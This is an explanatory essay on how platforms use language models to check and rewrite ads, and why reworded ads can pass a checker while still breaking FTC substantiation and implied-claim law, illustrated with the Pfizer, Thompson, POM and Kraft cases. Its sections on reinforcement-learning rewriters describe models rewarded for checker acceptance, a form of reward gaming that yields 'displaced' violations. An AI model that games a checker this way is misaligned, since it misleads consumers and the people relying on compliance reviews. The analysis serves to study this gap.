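# Language models as regulatory compliance checkers and the problem of displaced violations

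## How automated ad review and rewriting work

Automated ad review uses software to decide whether an ad may run on an online platform. Google, Meta, TikTok and their competitors check ads against their own rules before showing them, mostly with software. Language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, now do some of the checking. A *checker* is a model that labels an ad as compliant or non-compliant, and a *rewriter* is a model that edits a rejected ad so that it will pass the checker. Platforms have begun to offer rewriters to advertisers.

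Much of the appeal of automated review is that it can handle the volume of ads. According to Google's April 2026 announcement, *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, the company blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads in 2025 and caught over 99% of policy-violating ads before they ran. That percentage counts only violations of Google's own rules, and only those that someone noticed. Only two years earlier, *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (2024) described a much narrower system. Running a language model over every image ad took too much computing power to be practical, and Google's engineers evaluated their less compute-intensive method on a single policy, the one that restricts nudity and sexually suggestive content.

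### One rejected ad

TikTok's policy on deceptive ads, *Misleading and false content*, gives a lotion ad with the line "Get slim legs right away" as an example of a prohibited ad. If a small cosmetics company submitted a video containing that line, TikTok would check the ad, its landing page (the web page the ad links to) and its target audience, usually in about 24 hours, according to the platform's guide for advertisers. It is unclear how often a person takes part. TikTok's *Ad Review FAQs* answer "yes" to whether a person reviews ads, but add only that TikTok reviews all of them, and the next answer describes the review as automatic.

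Google and Meta disclose more about how they divide the work between software and human reviewers. Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* describes a system that relies primarily on automated tools, with manual review in some instances. Google's *How automation is used in content moderation* explains that the company's AI imitates human reviewers' past decisions. The software removes what it recognises as a violation and sends cases that depend on context to trained staff, whose decisions become training data for later models. Both companies examine an ad's text, images, video and landing page, and Google also considers the account's past violations. Neither lists the advertiser's test results or customer surveys among the things it examines, though both lists are open-ended.

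When the lotion ad fails review, the company gets a notice and sees the label "Disapproved" beside the ad in its TikTok account, where it can click through to an explanation and suggestions. TikTok's *What to do if your ad or ad group was rejected* lists three options: edit the ad, make a new one, or appeal. Finishing an edit sends the ad back into review. According to the FAQs, changing only the landing page does not, so once the ad is running, the company could put the old promise on its website without triggering another check. TikTok warns that such changes may affect later reviews and lead viewers to report the ad.

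Google's procedure is similar. According to Google's *About the ad review process*, an ad moves from "Under review" to either "Eligible" or "Disapproved", and any edit restarts the process. An advertiser who appeals must state either that the decision was wrong or that the ad has been changed to comply. Google's *Fix a disapproved ad or appeal a policy decision* allows three appeals per ad before the advertiser has to contact customer support. Since July 21, 2026, advertisers have been unable to appeal decisions more than six months old directly from their accounts. If an advertiser has fixed the problem but still loses the appeal, Google recommends a minor edit to the text or web address to trigger another review.

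Approval is provisional. Meta treats an edited ad as a new one, may review any ad again after it goes live, and warns that its process may miss violations. It also leaves advertisers responsible for obeying the law wherever they advertise, in addition to following Meta's own policies.

### From statute to checker

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices misleading advertising in the United States and enforces both consumer protection and competition law. Congress created it in 1914 to fight monopolies and, according to the FTC's history, added a broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices in 1938. That ban, in Section 5 of the FTC Act, makes unlawful any "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" (govinfo, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). The section does not give the FTC power over banks, airlines and a few other kinds of business.

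When the FTC has reason to believe that a company has broken Section 5, it can issue a complaint, hold a hearing and order the company to stop. The company can challenge the order in a federal court of appeals. For a long time, presidents could remove FTC commissioners only for causes such as neglect of duty, which gave the agency some protection from the White House. The Supreme Court struck down that restriction by six votes to three on June 29, 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, National Constitution Center). Section 5 did not change, but the president now has more control over how the agency enforces it.

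The statute does not define "deceptive," but the FTC does in its policy statements, which its guide for small businesses summarizes. According to the guide, an ad is deceptive if a statement or omission in it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a point important to their decision to buy or use the product. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The FTC also reads Section 5 as requiring an advertiser to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before the ad runs, as set out in the policy statement on substantiation that it still publishes (FTC, 1984). A reader of the lotion company's ad can see that it promises slim legs, but cannot see whether the company ever tested the lotion. The *legal standard*, what the law requires of the advertiser, therefore covers facts that do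 not appear in the ad.

*Platform policy*, a platform's rules for the ads it accepts, can be stricter than the law. TikTok bars absolute terms about a product and gives "Number 1 essence on TikTok" as an example, with no exception for an essence that really is number one. Policy can also be looser. Google's *Unreliable claims* requires advertisers who guarantee results to have a clear refund policy, whereas the FTC's guide says a money-back guarantee does not replace proof. Taboola, which places ads on publishers' websites, requires in *Exaggerated claim in the title* that the landing page support every statement in the headline. That rule catches a headline that claims more than the landing page does, but it does much less about an untested claim that appears in both.

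The checker only approximates the policy, so it is one step further from the law than the policy is. Google's models learn from reviewers' decisions, so they also pick up the reviewers' habits and mistakes. A checker can reject ads that the policy permits and accept ads that it forbids. Even if it applied the policy perfectly, its decisions would still depart from the law wherever the policy does.

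FTC staff do not clear ads in advance. According to the FTC's statement, even a favourable finding from an advertising self-regulation group will not automatically protect a company from prosecution. Approval by a business that sells the advertising space probably offers no more protection.

### How checkers and rewriters learn

In machine learning terms, a checker is a *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels. It usually computes the probability that an ad breaks a policy, say 0.8 for the lotion ad and the policy on misleading claims, and rejects the ad if that probability exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also rejects more compliant ads.

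A language model first learns from large quantities of general text. To adapt one to advertising, engineers often use *supervised fine-tuning*. They give the model examples of inputs with the desired answers and adjust its internal numbers to make such answers more probable. The examples might be ads with reviewers' labels for a checker, or rejected ads paired with acceptable versions for a rewriter. *RELATE* (2026) compares its new ad-text generator for a large platform with an older one of this type. Engineers had fine-tuned the older model on selected ads, including some that had drawn many clicks, and processed its output afterwards to enforce compliance.

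*Reinforcement learning* trains a model without showing it the desired answer. The model produces an attempt, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. This suits tasks in which good work is easier to score than to write by hand. But training favours whatever raises the score, including behaviour the engineers did not intend. An obvious reward for a rewriter is acceptance by the checker. *R^3* (2026) describes a system for rewriting ads that break policy, in which a model compares successful and failed rewrites of the same ad and draws lessons on how to pass compliance checks.

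Engineers can also use a language model to do the scoring. A *model used as a judge* receives the rule and the ad and decides whether the ad complies, and its verdict serves as a label or a reward. *ARGUS* (2026), a system for reviewing ads under changing policies, uses three roles. One model generates arguments that the ad breaks the policy, another generates arguments in the ad's defense, and an umpire model decides with the help of retrieved policy text. The umpire's decisions are used to correct outdated labels and as the reward for further training. The procedure is a serious attempt to keep a checker up to date with its policy, but it examines only the ad and the policy and does not check whether the advertiser ever ran a test.

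In *RELATE*, "compliance rate" means the share of generated ads that pass the platform's automated screening. Engineers need such a figure, and optimising it is reasonable if the aim is to get ads approved. But even if the screening system accepted every ad, for a score of 100%, some of the ads could still make claims without evidence.

### What the automatic fixes promise

TikTok offers one tool before submission and another after rejection. The first, Smart Fix, scans the draft ad. TikTok's *How to use Smart Fix for manual campaigns*, updated in January 2026, lists problems ranging from low video resolution to exaggerated or absolute claims "without related proof". That wording suggests that proof would resolve the problem, but the tool gives the advertiser nowhere to supply it. Smart Fix opens the video editor if the claim is in the video, but only shows a notification if the claim is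 in the ad text.

After a rejection, the advertiser may receive a generated policy fix. TikTok's *How to quickly fix ads with policy violations after ad submission*, updated in December 2025, describes a system that identifies the violated policy, highlights the offending words or sounds and offers a fix to preview or apply. The system can add a required disclaimer, "adjust sensitive or absolute claims", replace flagged text or change the spoken script. TikTok tells advertisers that the fix will bring the ad into compliance and speed up approval. The service covers the United States and seven countries in Asia and the Pacific. The steps TikTok describes include no request for evidence. Its policy does mention evidence for before-and-after comparisons, which it sometimes allows, but it accepts a clear disclaimer instead.

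Taboola has expanded its tool while describing it more cautiously. An earlier help page, Taboola's *Real-time Ad Compliance*, covered only grammar and faulty keyword insertion, in which the system fills a blank in a headline with a word chosen for the viewer. Its "Fix with AI" button offered new headlines or descriptions "with a higher chance of approval", and the page said that coverage of exaggerated claims was "coming soon". The version online in August 2026, Taboola's *AI-assisted Ad Compliance (Beta)*, adds thumbnail images and offers suggestions that "better align" with the policies of Taboola and its publishers. The advertiser can edit a suggestion before saving it, and the ad then goes through another review. The page no longer lists exaggerated claims as either covered or planned. Neither version requires evidence from the advertiser, an omission that would matter much more for a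 claim about weight loss than for a grammatical error.

Google's main change to ad review in 2026 was to make it faster. Google's *Faster ad creation with Real-Time Policy Reviews* describes a feature that gives advertisers a policy decision when they save an ad. If no problems are detected, the ad can start running almost immediately. The feature began with Responsive Search Ads, the text ads that Google assembles from an advertiser's headlines and descriptions, and Google planned to extend it to other campaign types in the second half of the year. It separates simple problems that the advertiser can fix right away, such as odd capitalisation or a broken link, from complex ones that require a certificate or an appeal.

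In April 2026 Google also announced that Ads Advisor, its AI agent for advertisers, would scan an account and website for the cause of a violation, explain how to fix it and confirm the fix before the advertiser appeals. Another assistant, Ask Advisor, can explain a rejection, suggest headlines and file the appeal on request. Under Google's instructions for Ask Advisor, advertisers are responsible for the accuracy of the suggestions they accept. The FTC also expects advertising agencies to check the evidence behind a claim themselves rather than rely on the client's assurance.

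The lotion company may well get its ad approved with a few clicks. Suppose a generated fix replaces "Get slim legs right away" with "Helps your legs look slimmer", and the new version passes. The company still has the same lotion and the same test results, if it has any. If those results support the milder claim, the edit has *cured* the violation. If viewers still understand from the new words or the pictures that the lotion slims their legs, and the company has no evidence that it does, the violation is *displaced*, meaning that the ad still breaches the legal standard, in another form or another part of the ad, after the flagged words are gone. A rewritten ad could pass the checker in either case.

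## What it takes to substantiate an advertising claim

The FTC's "reasonable basis" requirement dates from its 1972 decision in a case about a sunburn remedy. Lawyers call the evidence that meets this requirement *substantiation*.

In television ads for Un-Burn, Pfizer's sunburn remedy, a tanned model in a bikini told viewers that the product "anesthetizes nerves" and "relieves pain fast". FTC staff objected that Pfizer had no well-controlled scientific tests to support these claims. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the *Duke Law Journal*, Pfizer had not tested whether the product worked on people before the campaign. The company had guinea pig experiments with benzocaine, a local anesthetic, and pointed to clinical data showing that doctors had used the ingredients on sunburn for at least fifty years.

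The commissioners, who act as judges in such cases, held that a review of the medical literature or the informed judgment of experts might in some cases be enough, without controlled tests. But a claim made without a "reasonable basis" would break Section 5 even if it were true. An unsupported claim makes the buyer bear the risk that the product will not work, and the commissioners thought the manufacturer should bear it instead, by checking first. Competitors also lose customers to such claims, no matter how good their own prices and service are.

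The FTC had come close to this position in 1963, in a case about an inflatable swimming aid that supposedly made its wearer "unsinkable". It suggested that advertisers should make reasonable inquiries, but only where a false claim could injure someone. A prudent businessman's good-faith belief would have been enough. Pfizer extended the duty to claims that put only the buyer's money at risk.

In Pfizer, the FTC treated an unsupported claim as unfair. Its 1984 policy statement, appended to its decision against the Thompson Medical Company, added deception as a second ground. The statement's reasoning is that a company making an objective claim also implies that it has a reasonable basis for it, and consumers would rely less on the claim if they knew the company had none. A company without a reasonable basis therefore misleads consumers about something that matters to their decision as soon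 as the ad appears, even if the claim turns out to be true.

FTC lawyers distinguish false claims from unsupported claims in their complaints. *In the Matter of Thompson Medical Company, Inc* (1984) concerned Aspercreme, a rub for arthritis pain that contained no aspirin. The lawyers charged Thompson with making false claims, including that the cream contained aspirin. On the claim that it worked as well as aspirin tablets, they alleged only that the company did not "possess and rely upon" a reasonable basis when the ads ran, so they did not have to prove that Aspercreme was less effective than aspirin.

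### How much evidence is enough

The required level of proof varies by claim. Unless the ad states a particular level, the FTC weighs six factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of developing the evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. Nearly all of these factors called for strong evidence for Aspercreme's claim to relieve arthritis pain. The lotion company would probably need less evidence to claim that its lotion absorbs within a minute.

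The first two factors, claim and product, depend partly on whether buyers can judge the result for themselves. Arthritis patients who felt better after using Aspercreme mostly could not tell whether it was responsible. The administrative law judge who first heard the Thompson case found that about 35% of patients on average, and sometimes as many as 60%, report relief from a placebo. Arthritis pain also comes and goes without treatment, rubbing soothes it whatever the cream contains, and many users were taking other medicines. Buyers of the lotion, by contrast, can rub it in and time the result themselves.

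If the pain claim was false, people in the early stages of a rheumatic disease might treat themselves with an ineffective cream while the disease progressed toward permanent disability. They would probably keep buying it, since they could not tell from their own experience that it didn't work. A buyer misled by a false claim about absorption loses only the price of a bottle of lotion and might stain some clothing.

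The next two factors are the benefits of a true claim and the cost of proving it. According to the FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, which agency staff issued in December 2022, the FTC often weighs these together so that expensive research does not keep valuable information from the public. An effective rub would have helped patients who get upset stomachs from aspirin. But expert witnesses put the cost of a controlled trial at $10,000 to $15,000, which the judge considered modest. Timing the lotion on a few dozen volunteers should cost even less.

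Experts in medical research expected at least two well-controlled trials of a pain reliever, as did the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs. A cosmetic chemist would probably accept a simple timed test of a lotion.

Thompson objected that its cream was mild and harmless, and that requiring trials would limit the useful information available to consumers. In the decision the FTC (1984) published with its final order, the judge replied that an unproven remedy posed a real danger to people who treated themselves with it, and he required two trials. According to vLex's *Thompson Medical Co., Inc. v. F.T.C*, the final order also required at least two double-blinded clinical studies before Thompson could compare Aspercreme with other pain remedies. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 1986.

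The factors are less helpful for the many claims that fall between these two. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* pointed out in 1973 that an advertiser could weigh every factor and the FTC could weigh the same factors and reach the opposite result. That is still a fair complaint, because the FTC has never assigned weights to the factors.

### Claims that promise proof, and claims about health

An ad's wording can raise the level of proof the advertiser needs. *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, distinguishes two kinds of claim. An *efficacy claim*, such as "relieves joint pain", suggests that a product works, and the six factors determine how much evidence it needs. An *establishment claim* suggests that science has shown that the product works. If the ad cites specific proof, such as "two clinical trials", the advertiser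 must have that proof. If it refers to proof only in general terms, such as "medically proven", the advertiser needs enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientific community.

An ad that misrepresents the evidence for a product is deceptive even if the company has other studies that prove the benefit. In one such ad, an example from the FTC's guidance, the advertiser boasts of "Nobel Prize-Winning" research and "$5 Million in NIH Research" (the US National Institutes of Health). The prize was for an unrelated use of the ingredient, and the NIH studied the ingredient's safety, not whether it worked.

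For health claims in general, the FTC requires *competent and reliable scientific evidence*. Its staff define this as tests or studies that experts in the relevant field have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be sufficient in light of all other reliable research, so a company cannot rely on a favourable study while ignoring unfavourable ones.

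In most cases staff expect randomized controlled trials, in which participants are randomly assigned to receive the product or to join a comparison group, ideally one that receives a placebo. Neither the participants nor the researchers should know who is in which group. The difference between the groups must be statistically significant and large enough to matter to consumers' health. Animal and test-tube studies count only as supporting material, and customer surveys do not count, since a placebo effect could explain a result such as 75% of buyers reporting a better memory. Staff make an exception where trials are not feasible and experts accept a substitute. For example, if a trial would take at least ten years, they would allow a claim that a supplement helps preserve eyesight into old age based on two large observational studies.

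POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice and supplements, had far more research than most advertisers. By 2010 the company, its owners and an affiliate had spent over $35 million on more than one hundred studies. Its ads cited such studies to support claims about heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. One of the heart studies compared ten patients who drank concentrated pomegranate juice every day for a year with nine others. The FTC found that experts in cardiology and urology would require randomized, double-blinded, placebo-controlled trials for claims like these, and that POM's studies did not qualify. The D.C. Circuit upheld both findings because substantial evidence supported them, but it did not reassess the science itself.

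Under the POM ruling, a company may make a health claim without a randomized trial if the ad effectively discloses the limits of the research, for instance by stating that the evidence is inconclusive. POM had described its studies as "promising", "initial" or "preliminary", but the court did not accept those words as a disclaimer.

The FTC had also ordered POM not to claim that its products treat or prevent any disease unless it had two randomized trials. The court reduced the number to one. It accepted that POM's record of misrepresentation justified an order covering every disease, but it found no adequate reason to require a second trial for every disease claim. Crowell & Moring's *The D.C. Circuit's POM Wonderful Decision* notes that two trials might still be appropriate in another case. The order applies only to POM and its associates. For other advertisers, the number of trials depends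 on what experts would require for the particular claim.

Industry lawyers argue that FTC staff now demand more than the courts do. King & Spalding's *It's Not Just for Dietary Supplements Anymore* says that under the agency's 1998 guidance, staff would consider all forms of reliable research, including animal studies where experts accepted them as substitutes. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* accuses the agency of trying since about 2010 to hold other products to the standard for drugs. JD Supra's *The FTC's New Guidance on Health* argues that case law has never supported randomized trials as the default. For disease claims, that is hard to reconcile with POM, where the court upheld a requirement for randomized trials. The critics' argument is stronger for milder health benefits, because the expert testimony in POM concerned disease. The guidance is not binding law, as its preface states.

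### Puffery and late evidence

The duty to substantiate covers only objective claims. It does not cover *puffery*, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that reasonable buyers do not take it as a statement of fact. In 1936 Senator Burton Wheeler, a sponsor of the law that later banned deceptive practices, told colleagues that the FTC could ordinarily do nothing about a manufacturer who honestly called his rayon the best in the world. One ad can contain both puffery and an objective claim. In a 1963 case, the FTC dismissed as hyperbole the claim that a swimming aid was "invisible" under a bathing suit, but found the claim that it was "unsinkable" deceptive.

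The FTC currently interprets puffery broadly, at least in corporate image advertising. The District of Columbia has sued ExxonMobil and other oil companies over their advertising, and in late 2026 the FTC sided with the companies. In its *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae*, which does not bind the court, the FTC argues that their ads about reputation, sustainability and brand identity are puffery and that their qualified claims about "cleaner" and "greener" products are not deceptive.

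A checker that enforces TikTok's ban on absolute terms will block some lawful puffery. "Get slim legs right away" is a factual claim rather than puffery, because people can test it by measuring their legs.

A company that publishes a claim before gathering evidence for it breaks the law even if the claim is true, but later evidence may affect how the FTC responds. The agency can decide not to bring a case, and according to its 1984 statement, a complaint is often inappropriate if later evidence proves the claim true. The FTC may also use later results to judge the company's original evidence, perhaps because they show that an apparent flaw made no practical difference. It will not accept entirely new evidence in place of the old. It may also write a narrower order if evidence at trial suggests that the claim is true.

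### The case against the doctrine

A rule that can make a true statement unlawful has clear drawbacks. A small company may have a lotion that works but no money for a trial. If it keeps quiet, customers never learn about a product that would have helped them, and larger companies face less competition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit's POM Wonderful Decision Calls Into Question* (2015) quotes the POM judges' warning that requiring extra trials without good reason could deny consumers "useful, truthful information" about products that can treat or prevent serious disease.

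The FTC's six factors partly address the expense of proving a claim, because they include that cost and the benefits of the claim if it is true. A company can also make a narrower claim that its evidence supports. This is reasonable for most products, but it does not help a company whose only selling point is an effect it cannot afford to prove.

The substantiation requirement also faces a constitutional objection. The First Amendment protects advertising only if it concerns lawful activity and is not misleading. The FTC reasons that an unsupported claim is misleading, so the government may prohibit it. Critics can reply that this assumes what the agency needs to show, since a true statement is not obviously misleading just because the advertiser failed to run a trial. The drug company Bristol-Myers challenged the requirement on First Amendment grounds before the Second Circuit in *Bristol-Myers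 Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1984), but precedent has so far favoured the FTC.

The most recent challenge, over what the statute requires, comes from Xlear, which makes nasal sprays containing the sweetener xylitol. The government sued the company in 2021 over claims that its spray could prevent and treat COVID-19, and dropped the case in March 2025. By then the company's head had spent $3 million fighting it, he told KFF Health News. Xlear then sued the FTC, arguing that Section 5 has never made a claim unlawful merely for being "unsubstantiated", according to the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Hygiene Product Company Sues FTC Over Health Claim Requirements* (2025). It relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. The argument would turn FTC law "on its head" if it succeeded,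 according to Reed Smith's *No Substantiation, No Problem*.

On July 27, 2026, a federal judge in Utah dismissed the suit without deciding whether Xlear was right. The company was asking about ads it had not yet made, and whether an ad is deceptive depends on its content, according to *challenge to FTC's substantiation requirement isn't yet ripe* (2026), a post on the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's blog. The judge also said that the FTC's policy statements do not themselves determine anyone's rights or obligations. The doctrine therefore stands for now. In *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed*, Gordon, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) expect the argument to return when another company defends itself against the FTC. Tushnet's post suggests it could return in Texas, where courts are hearing cases about gender-affirming care. In one of them, the FTC and several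 states accuse a professional association of falsely advertising a "medical consensus", according to Law360's *FTC Claims Trans Health Org. Lied About Medical Consensus*.

Xlear's reading of the statute is plausible. Section 5 prohibits deceptive practices and does not mention evidence. The FTC can respond that an unsupported claim *is* deceptive, because consumers assume the company has a reasonable basis for it. But that is a factual assertion about consumers, which the 1984 statement largely takes for granted, and a judge who owes the agency no deference might want to see surveys. The older argument, that making unsupported claims is unfair, looks weaker when the claim is true, since the modern test requires substantial injury and a buyer whose lotion works has not obviously suffered any.

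Until a court rules otherwise, ignoring the substantiation doctrine could be expensive. The FTC (2023) notified roughly 670 sellers of supplements, over-the-counter drugs and similar products that they could face civil penalties for making claims without adequate substantiation.

Britain's code for non-broadcast advertising states a similar duty outright, whereas the FTC has to derive it from a ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Rule 3.7 of the code requires marketers to hold documentary evidence before publication for claims that consumers are likely to regard as objective. If they cannot produce it, the Advertising Standards Authority, an industry-funded regulator, may treat the claim as misleading.

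### Two identical ads

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, run identical ads for their skin lotions with the claim "Firms skin in four weeks". Alder's ad is lawful because the company ran a good trial before publishing it, and the results support the claim. Birch's ad is unlawful because the company tested nothing and has no other evidence.

A checker that sees only the ads receives the same input both times, so it must give the same verdict. Approving both ads lets Birch's violation through and rejecting both blocks a lawful ad, so either way the checker makes exactly one mistake under the legal standard.

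Language models often choose their output partly by chance, so the same ad might pass one check and fail the next. This randomness does not reduce the expected number of mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the checker approves the ad. It wrongly rejects Alder with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly approves Birch with probability *p*, so the expected number of mistakes is (1 − *p*) + *p* = 1 for any *p*.

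How much this matters depends on how well an ad's wording predicts whether the company has adequate evidence. Suppose a share *q* of the companies that publish a particular ad have that evidence. Approving them all gives an error rate of 1 − *q*, and rejecting them all gives an error rate of *q*. A checker that sees only the ad cannot have an expected error rate below the smaller of these two numbers. If 90% of companies that advertise an absorption time have measured it, approving every such ad is wrong 10% of the time, which a platform might tolerate. If only 60% of companies with a skin-firming claim have run a trial, the minimum error rate is 40%.

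For some ads the minimum is close to zero. No test is likely to support a claim of instantly slim legs, so a checker can safely reject it. The checker can also approve pure puffery, which needs no evidence. Plausible objective claims are harder. A larger model or more training examples might give a better estimate of *q*, but they would not let the checker tell Alder from Birch. The checker's measured accuracy would not reveal this problem if human reviewers labelled the test ads without seeing any evidence.

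More information about an advertiser can improve a guess about whether it ran a trial. Google, for example, considers an account's past violations, and a company with a long record of them may be less likely to have run one. FTC investigators instead ask the company for its evidence, in a private letter or, if necessary, a formal demand.

If Birch completes a good trial in May and the results support its claim, the ad it ran in April was still unlawful, but the same ad would be lawful in June. The checker would not detect the difference because the wording is identical.

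The problem would remain if a court accepted Xlear's argument and limited Section 5 to claims that are false or misleading about the product. The two ads would be identical even if Alder's lotion firmed skin and Birch's did nothing.

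## Why changing the words may leave the claim in place

Two ads with different wording can make the same claim, and then both advertisers need the same proof. Even identical ads can differ in legality if only one advertiser has that proof. American regulators consider the message consumers take from the whole ad. An automated fix usually changes a few words or adds a line of text, which often leaves that message unchanged.

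### Express and implied claims

An *express claim* states a fact about the product directly, while an *implied claim* conveys one without stating it. In *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, a federal appeals court ruling on cheese advertising, Judge Flaum (1992) illustrated the difference with a car that gets only 10 miles per gallon. One ad states that it gets 30. Another calls the car the "Miser", shows it driving past one gas station after another and describes it as inexpensive to run. Both ads are deceptive, but only the first gives a reader a number to compare with a test result.

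Under its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) determines the meaning of an express claim from its words. To find implied claims, it examines the whole ad, including how phrases are placed next to one another, and sometimes it also needs surveys or expert opinion. It judges the ad by its *net impression*, the overall message the ad conveys. Borrowing an appeals court's image, the FTC says it will examine "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately".

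Two older FTC cases show that a claim can survive without a particular word. The Listerine label printed "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" immediately before a list of uses that included colds and sore throats. The FTC concluded from this order that the label promised to prevent, cure or relieve colds by killing germs. Ads for the painkiller Anacin generally did not contain the word "established", but the FTC found that many of them, viewed as a whole, conveyed that Anacin's superiority was scientifically proven.

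An ad needs to mislead only a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers to be deceptive, and according to the FTC staff's guidance on health products, the agency has found 10% to 22% sufficient. Advertisers are not liable for foolish readings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if an ad has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the advertiser is liable for the false one. An edit that gives four readers in five the right idea might therefore still leave the ad deceptive.

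Suppose the lotion company's milder line, "Helps your legs look slimmer", accompanies a video of a tape measure closing around a thinner thigh. Many viewers will probably conclude that the lotion makes legs thinner, and the company then needs a reasonable basis for that claim, just as if the ad had made it in words.

### One word and a footnote

In the early 1980s, Kraft was losing sales of its Singles, individually wrapped cheese slices, to cheaper imitations made mostly of water and vegetable oil. It responded with a campaign about the five ounces of milk that go into each slice. In the "Skimp" commercial, a mother admits that she thought of buying imitation slices for her daughter. She explains that they use hardly any milk, but "Kraft has five ounces per slice", and adds, "So her little bones get calcium they need to grow." Meanwhile, milk fills a glass to a five-ounce mark.

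Kraft did use five ounces of milk per slice. But about 30% of the calcium is lost in processing, and most imitation slices contained roughly as much calcium as Singles. The FTC charged Kraft with falsely implying that a slice has as much calcium as five ounces of milk and more calcium than most imitation slices. Kraft conceded that both claims would be false, but disputed that its ads made them and that buyers cared.

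Kraft edited the Skimp ads while they were running. In January 1986, it changed "has five ounces" to "is made from five ounces", which is more accurate because it describes the ingredients rather than the contents of the finished slice. In March 1987, it added a note that a slice has "70% of the calcium of five ounces of milk". The note appeared in small text on the television screen and as a footnote in the print ads.

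The administrative law judge who first heard the case found that these changes did not dispel the implied claim about milk. He considered the new wording and the note confusing and easy to miss. The ads still placed milk next to calcium.

The commissioners' analysis helps to explain why replacing one word achieved so little. They identified four elements of the Skimp ads that equated a slice with five ounces of milk: the word "has"; the repeated figure of five ounces; the word "so", which links the milk to the calcium; and the picture of milk rising to the mark, which the commercial later superimposed on the package. Kraft's first edit replaced "has" and left the other three.

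A second set of ads never relied on "has". In "Class Picture", an announcer says that half of American schoolchildren get too little calcium, that Kraft "is made from five ounces of milk per slice" and that the slices are therefore "concentrated with calcium". These ads also carried the 70% note. The FTC still found that they equated a slice with five ounces of milk, and the appeals court upheld the finding. Kraft objected that only one of the four elements was present. Flaum replied that the claim did not require all four, and pointed to another element that reinforced it, the phrase "5 oz. milk slice" inside a picture of a glass on the package.

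Kraft also argued that every statement in the ads was true. The judges accepted this but did not think it helped Kraft, since the average shopper does not know that milk loses calcium when it is made into cheese. A checker that compared each sentence with the facts would have found nothing wrong with "is made from five ounces".

ABC had asked Kraft for proof of the milk and calcium claims before the ads ran, and Kraft's advertising agency had warned Kraft about them in a legal memorandum. After a consumer group complained in October 1985, an executive recommended keeping the text unchanged, crediting the text with much of the product's first sales growth in four years. Kraft also rejected alternative versions that would have eased the concerns. The FTC inferred that Kraft thought the calcium claim was helping to sell cheese, and the court found the inference reasonable.

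### Reading an ad without a survey

The commissioners decided what the Kraft ads implied mostly by watching and reading them. Kraft mainly argued on appeal that they should have been required to use evidence from consumers. An implied claim is by definition not stated, and what people infer depends on their education, their experience with the product and where they see the ad. Five commissioners, most of them with little background in advertising, cannot reliably guess what consumers will infer. They also read the ad already knowing from the complaint which claim to look for.

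Kraft commissioned a consumer survey after the ads had run, and only an insignificant share of respondents detected the claims the FTC alleged. It also pointed out that when competitors sue each other over misleading ads under a different statute, the Lanham Act, judges generally want proof of what consumers understood. Finally, it raised a free speech objection. Kraft argued that if a company could test an ad, find no misleading message and still lose, it would stop making factual comparisons and run vague "feel good" ads.

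The court rejected all of this as a matter of law. Flaum wrote that implied claims range from the obvious to the barely discernible, and that the FTC may rely on its own reasoned analysis as long as a claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". For less obvious claims, the FTC does not have "license to go on a fishing expedition". On free speech, the court followed a Supreme Court decision that no survey is needed when a deception is as plain as it was in that case. A lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they would still owe costs. Judges ask for surveys in Lanham Act cases because they have less experience of deceptive advertising than the FTC.

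The court was more receptive to Kraft's argument as policy, calling the case for making consumer evidence the rule "compelling" and advising the FTC to settle on a consistent survey method. In a separate opinion, Judge Manion agreed with the result but worried that the FTC could avoid surveys by declaring an implied claim obvious.

The ruling is strong authority on what the FTC may conclude from an ad, but weaker evidence of what shoppers thought in 1986. The judges asked only whether substantial evidence supported the FTC's findings, and did not decide for themselves how consumers understood the ads. The FTC examined the consumer evidence after reading the ads, and found that some of it came from unsound tests and that none of it refuted the agency's conclusions. Anyone who wants to know whether an edit changes what people believe needs a *copy test*, an experiment that shows consumers an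 ad and records what they think it means.

### Adding "up to", then adding an average

The FTC commissioned an experiment on a print ad by Bristol Windows, which promised in large capitals that its windows were "proven to save up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills. Hastak and Murphy (2012), in *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim*, tested two common kinds of edit. One version of the ad kept "up to", a second omitted it, and a third kept it and added a boxed sentence at the bottom stating that the average owner saves about 25%.

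Interviewers questioned 360 homeowners in five shopping malls across the United States. Each homeowner saw one randomly assigned version and handed it back before answering. The analysis covers the 344 who could identify the product and brand, or about 115 per version.

| Response | "Up to 47%" | "47%" | "Up to 47%" plus average of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ad promised savings of 47% (no mention of "up to") | 45.6% | 58.3% | 36.5% |
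| According to the ad, half or more of users save about 47% | 48.2% | 40.9% | 46.1% |
| In my opinion, all or almost all users save about 47% | 26.3% | 23.5% | 13.0% |
| Average saving that respondents expected for users | 37.1% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

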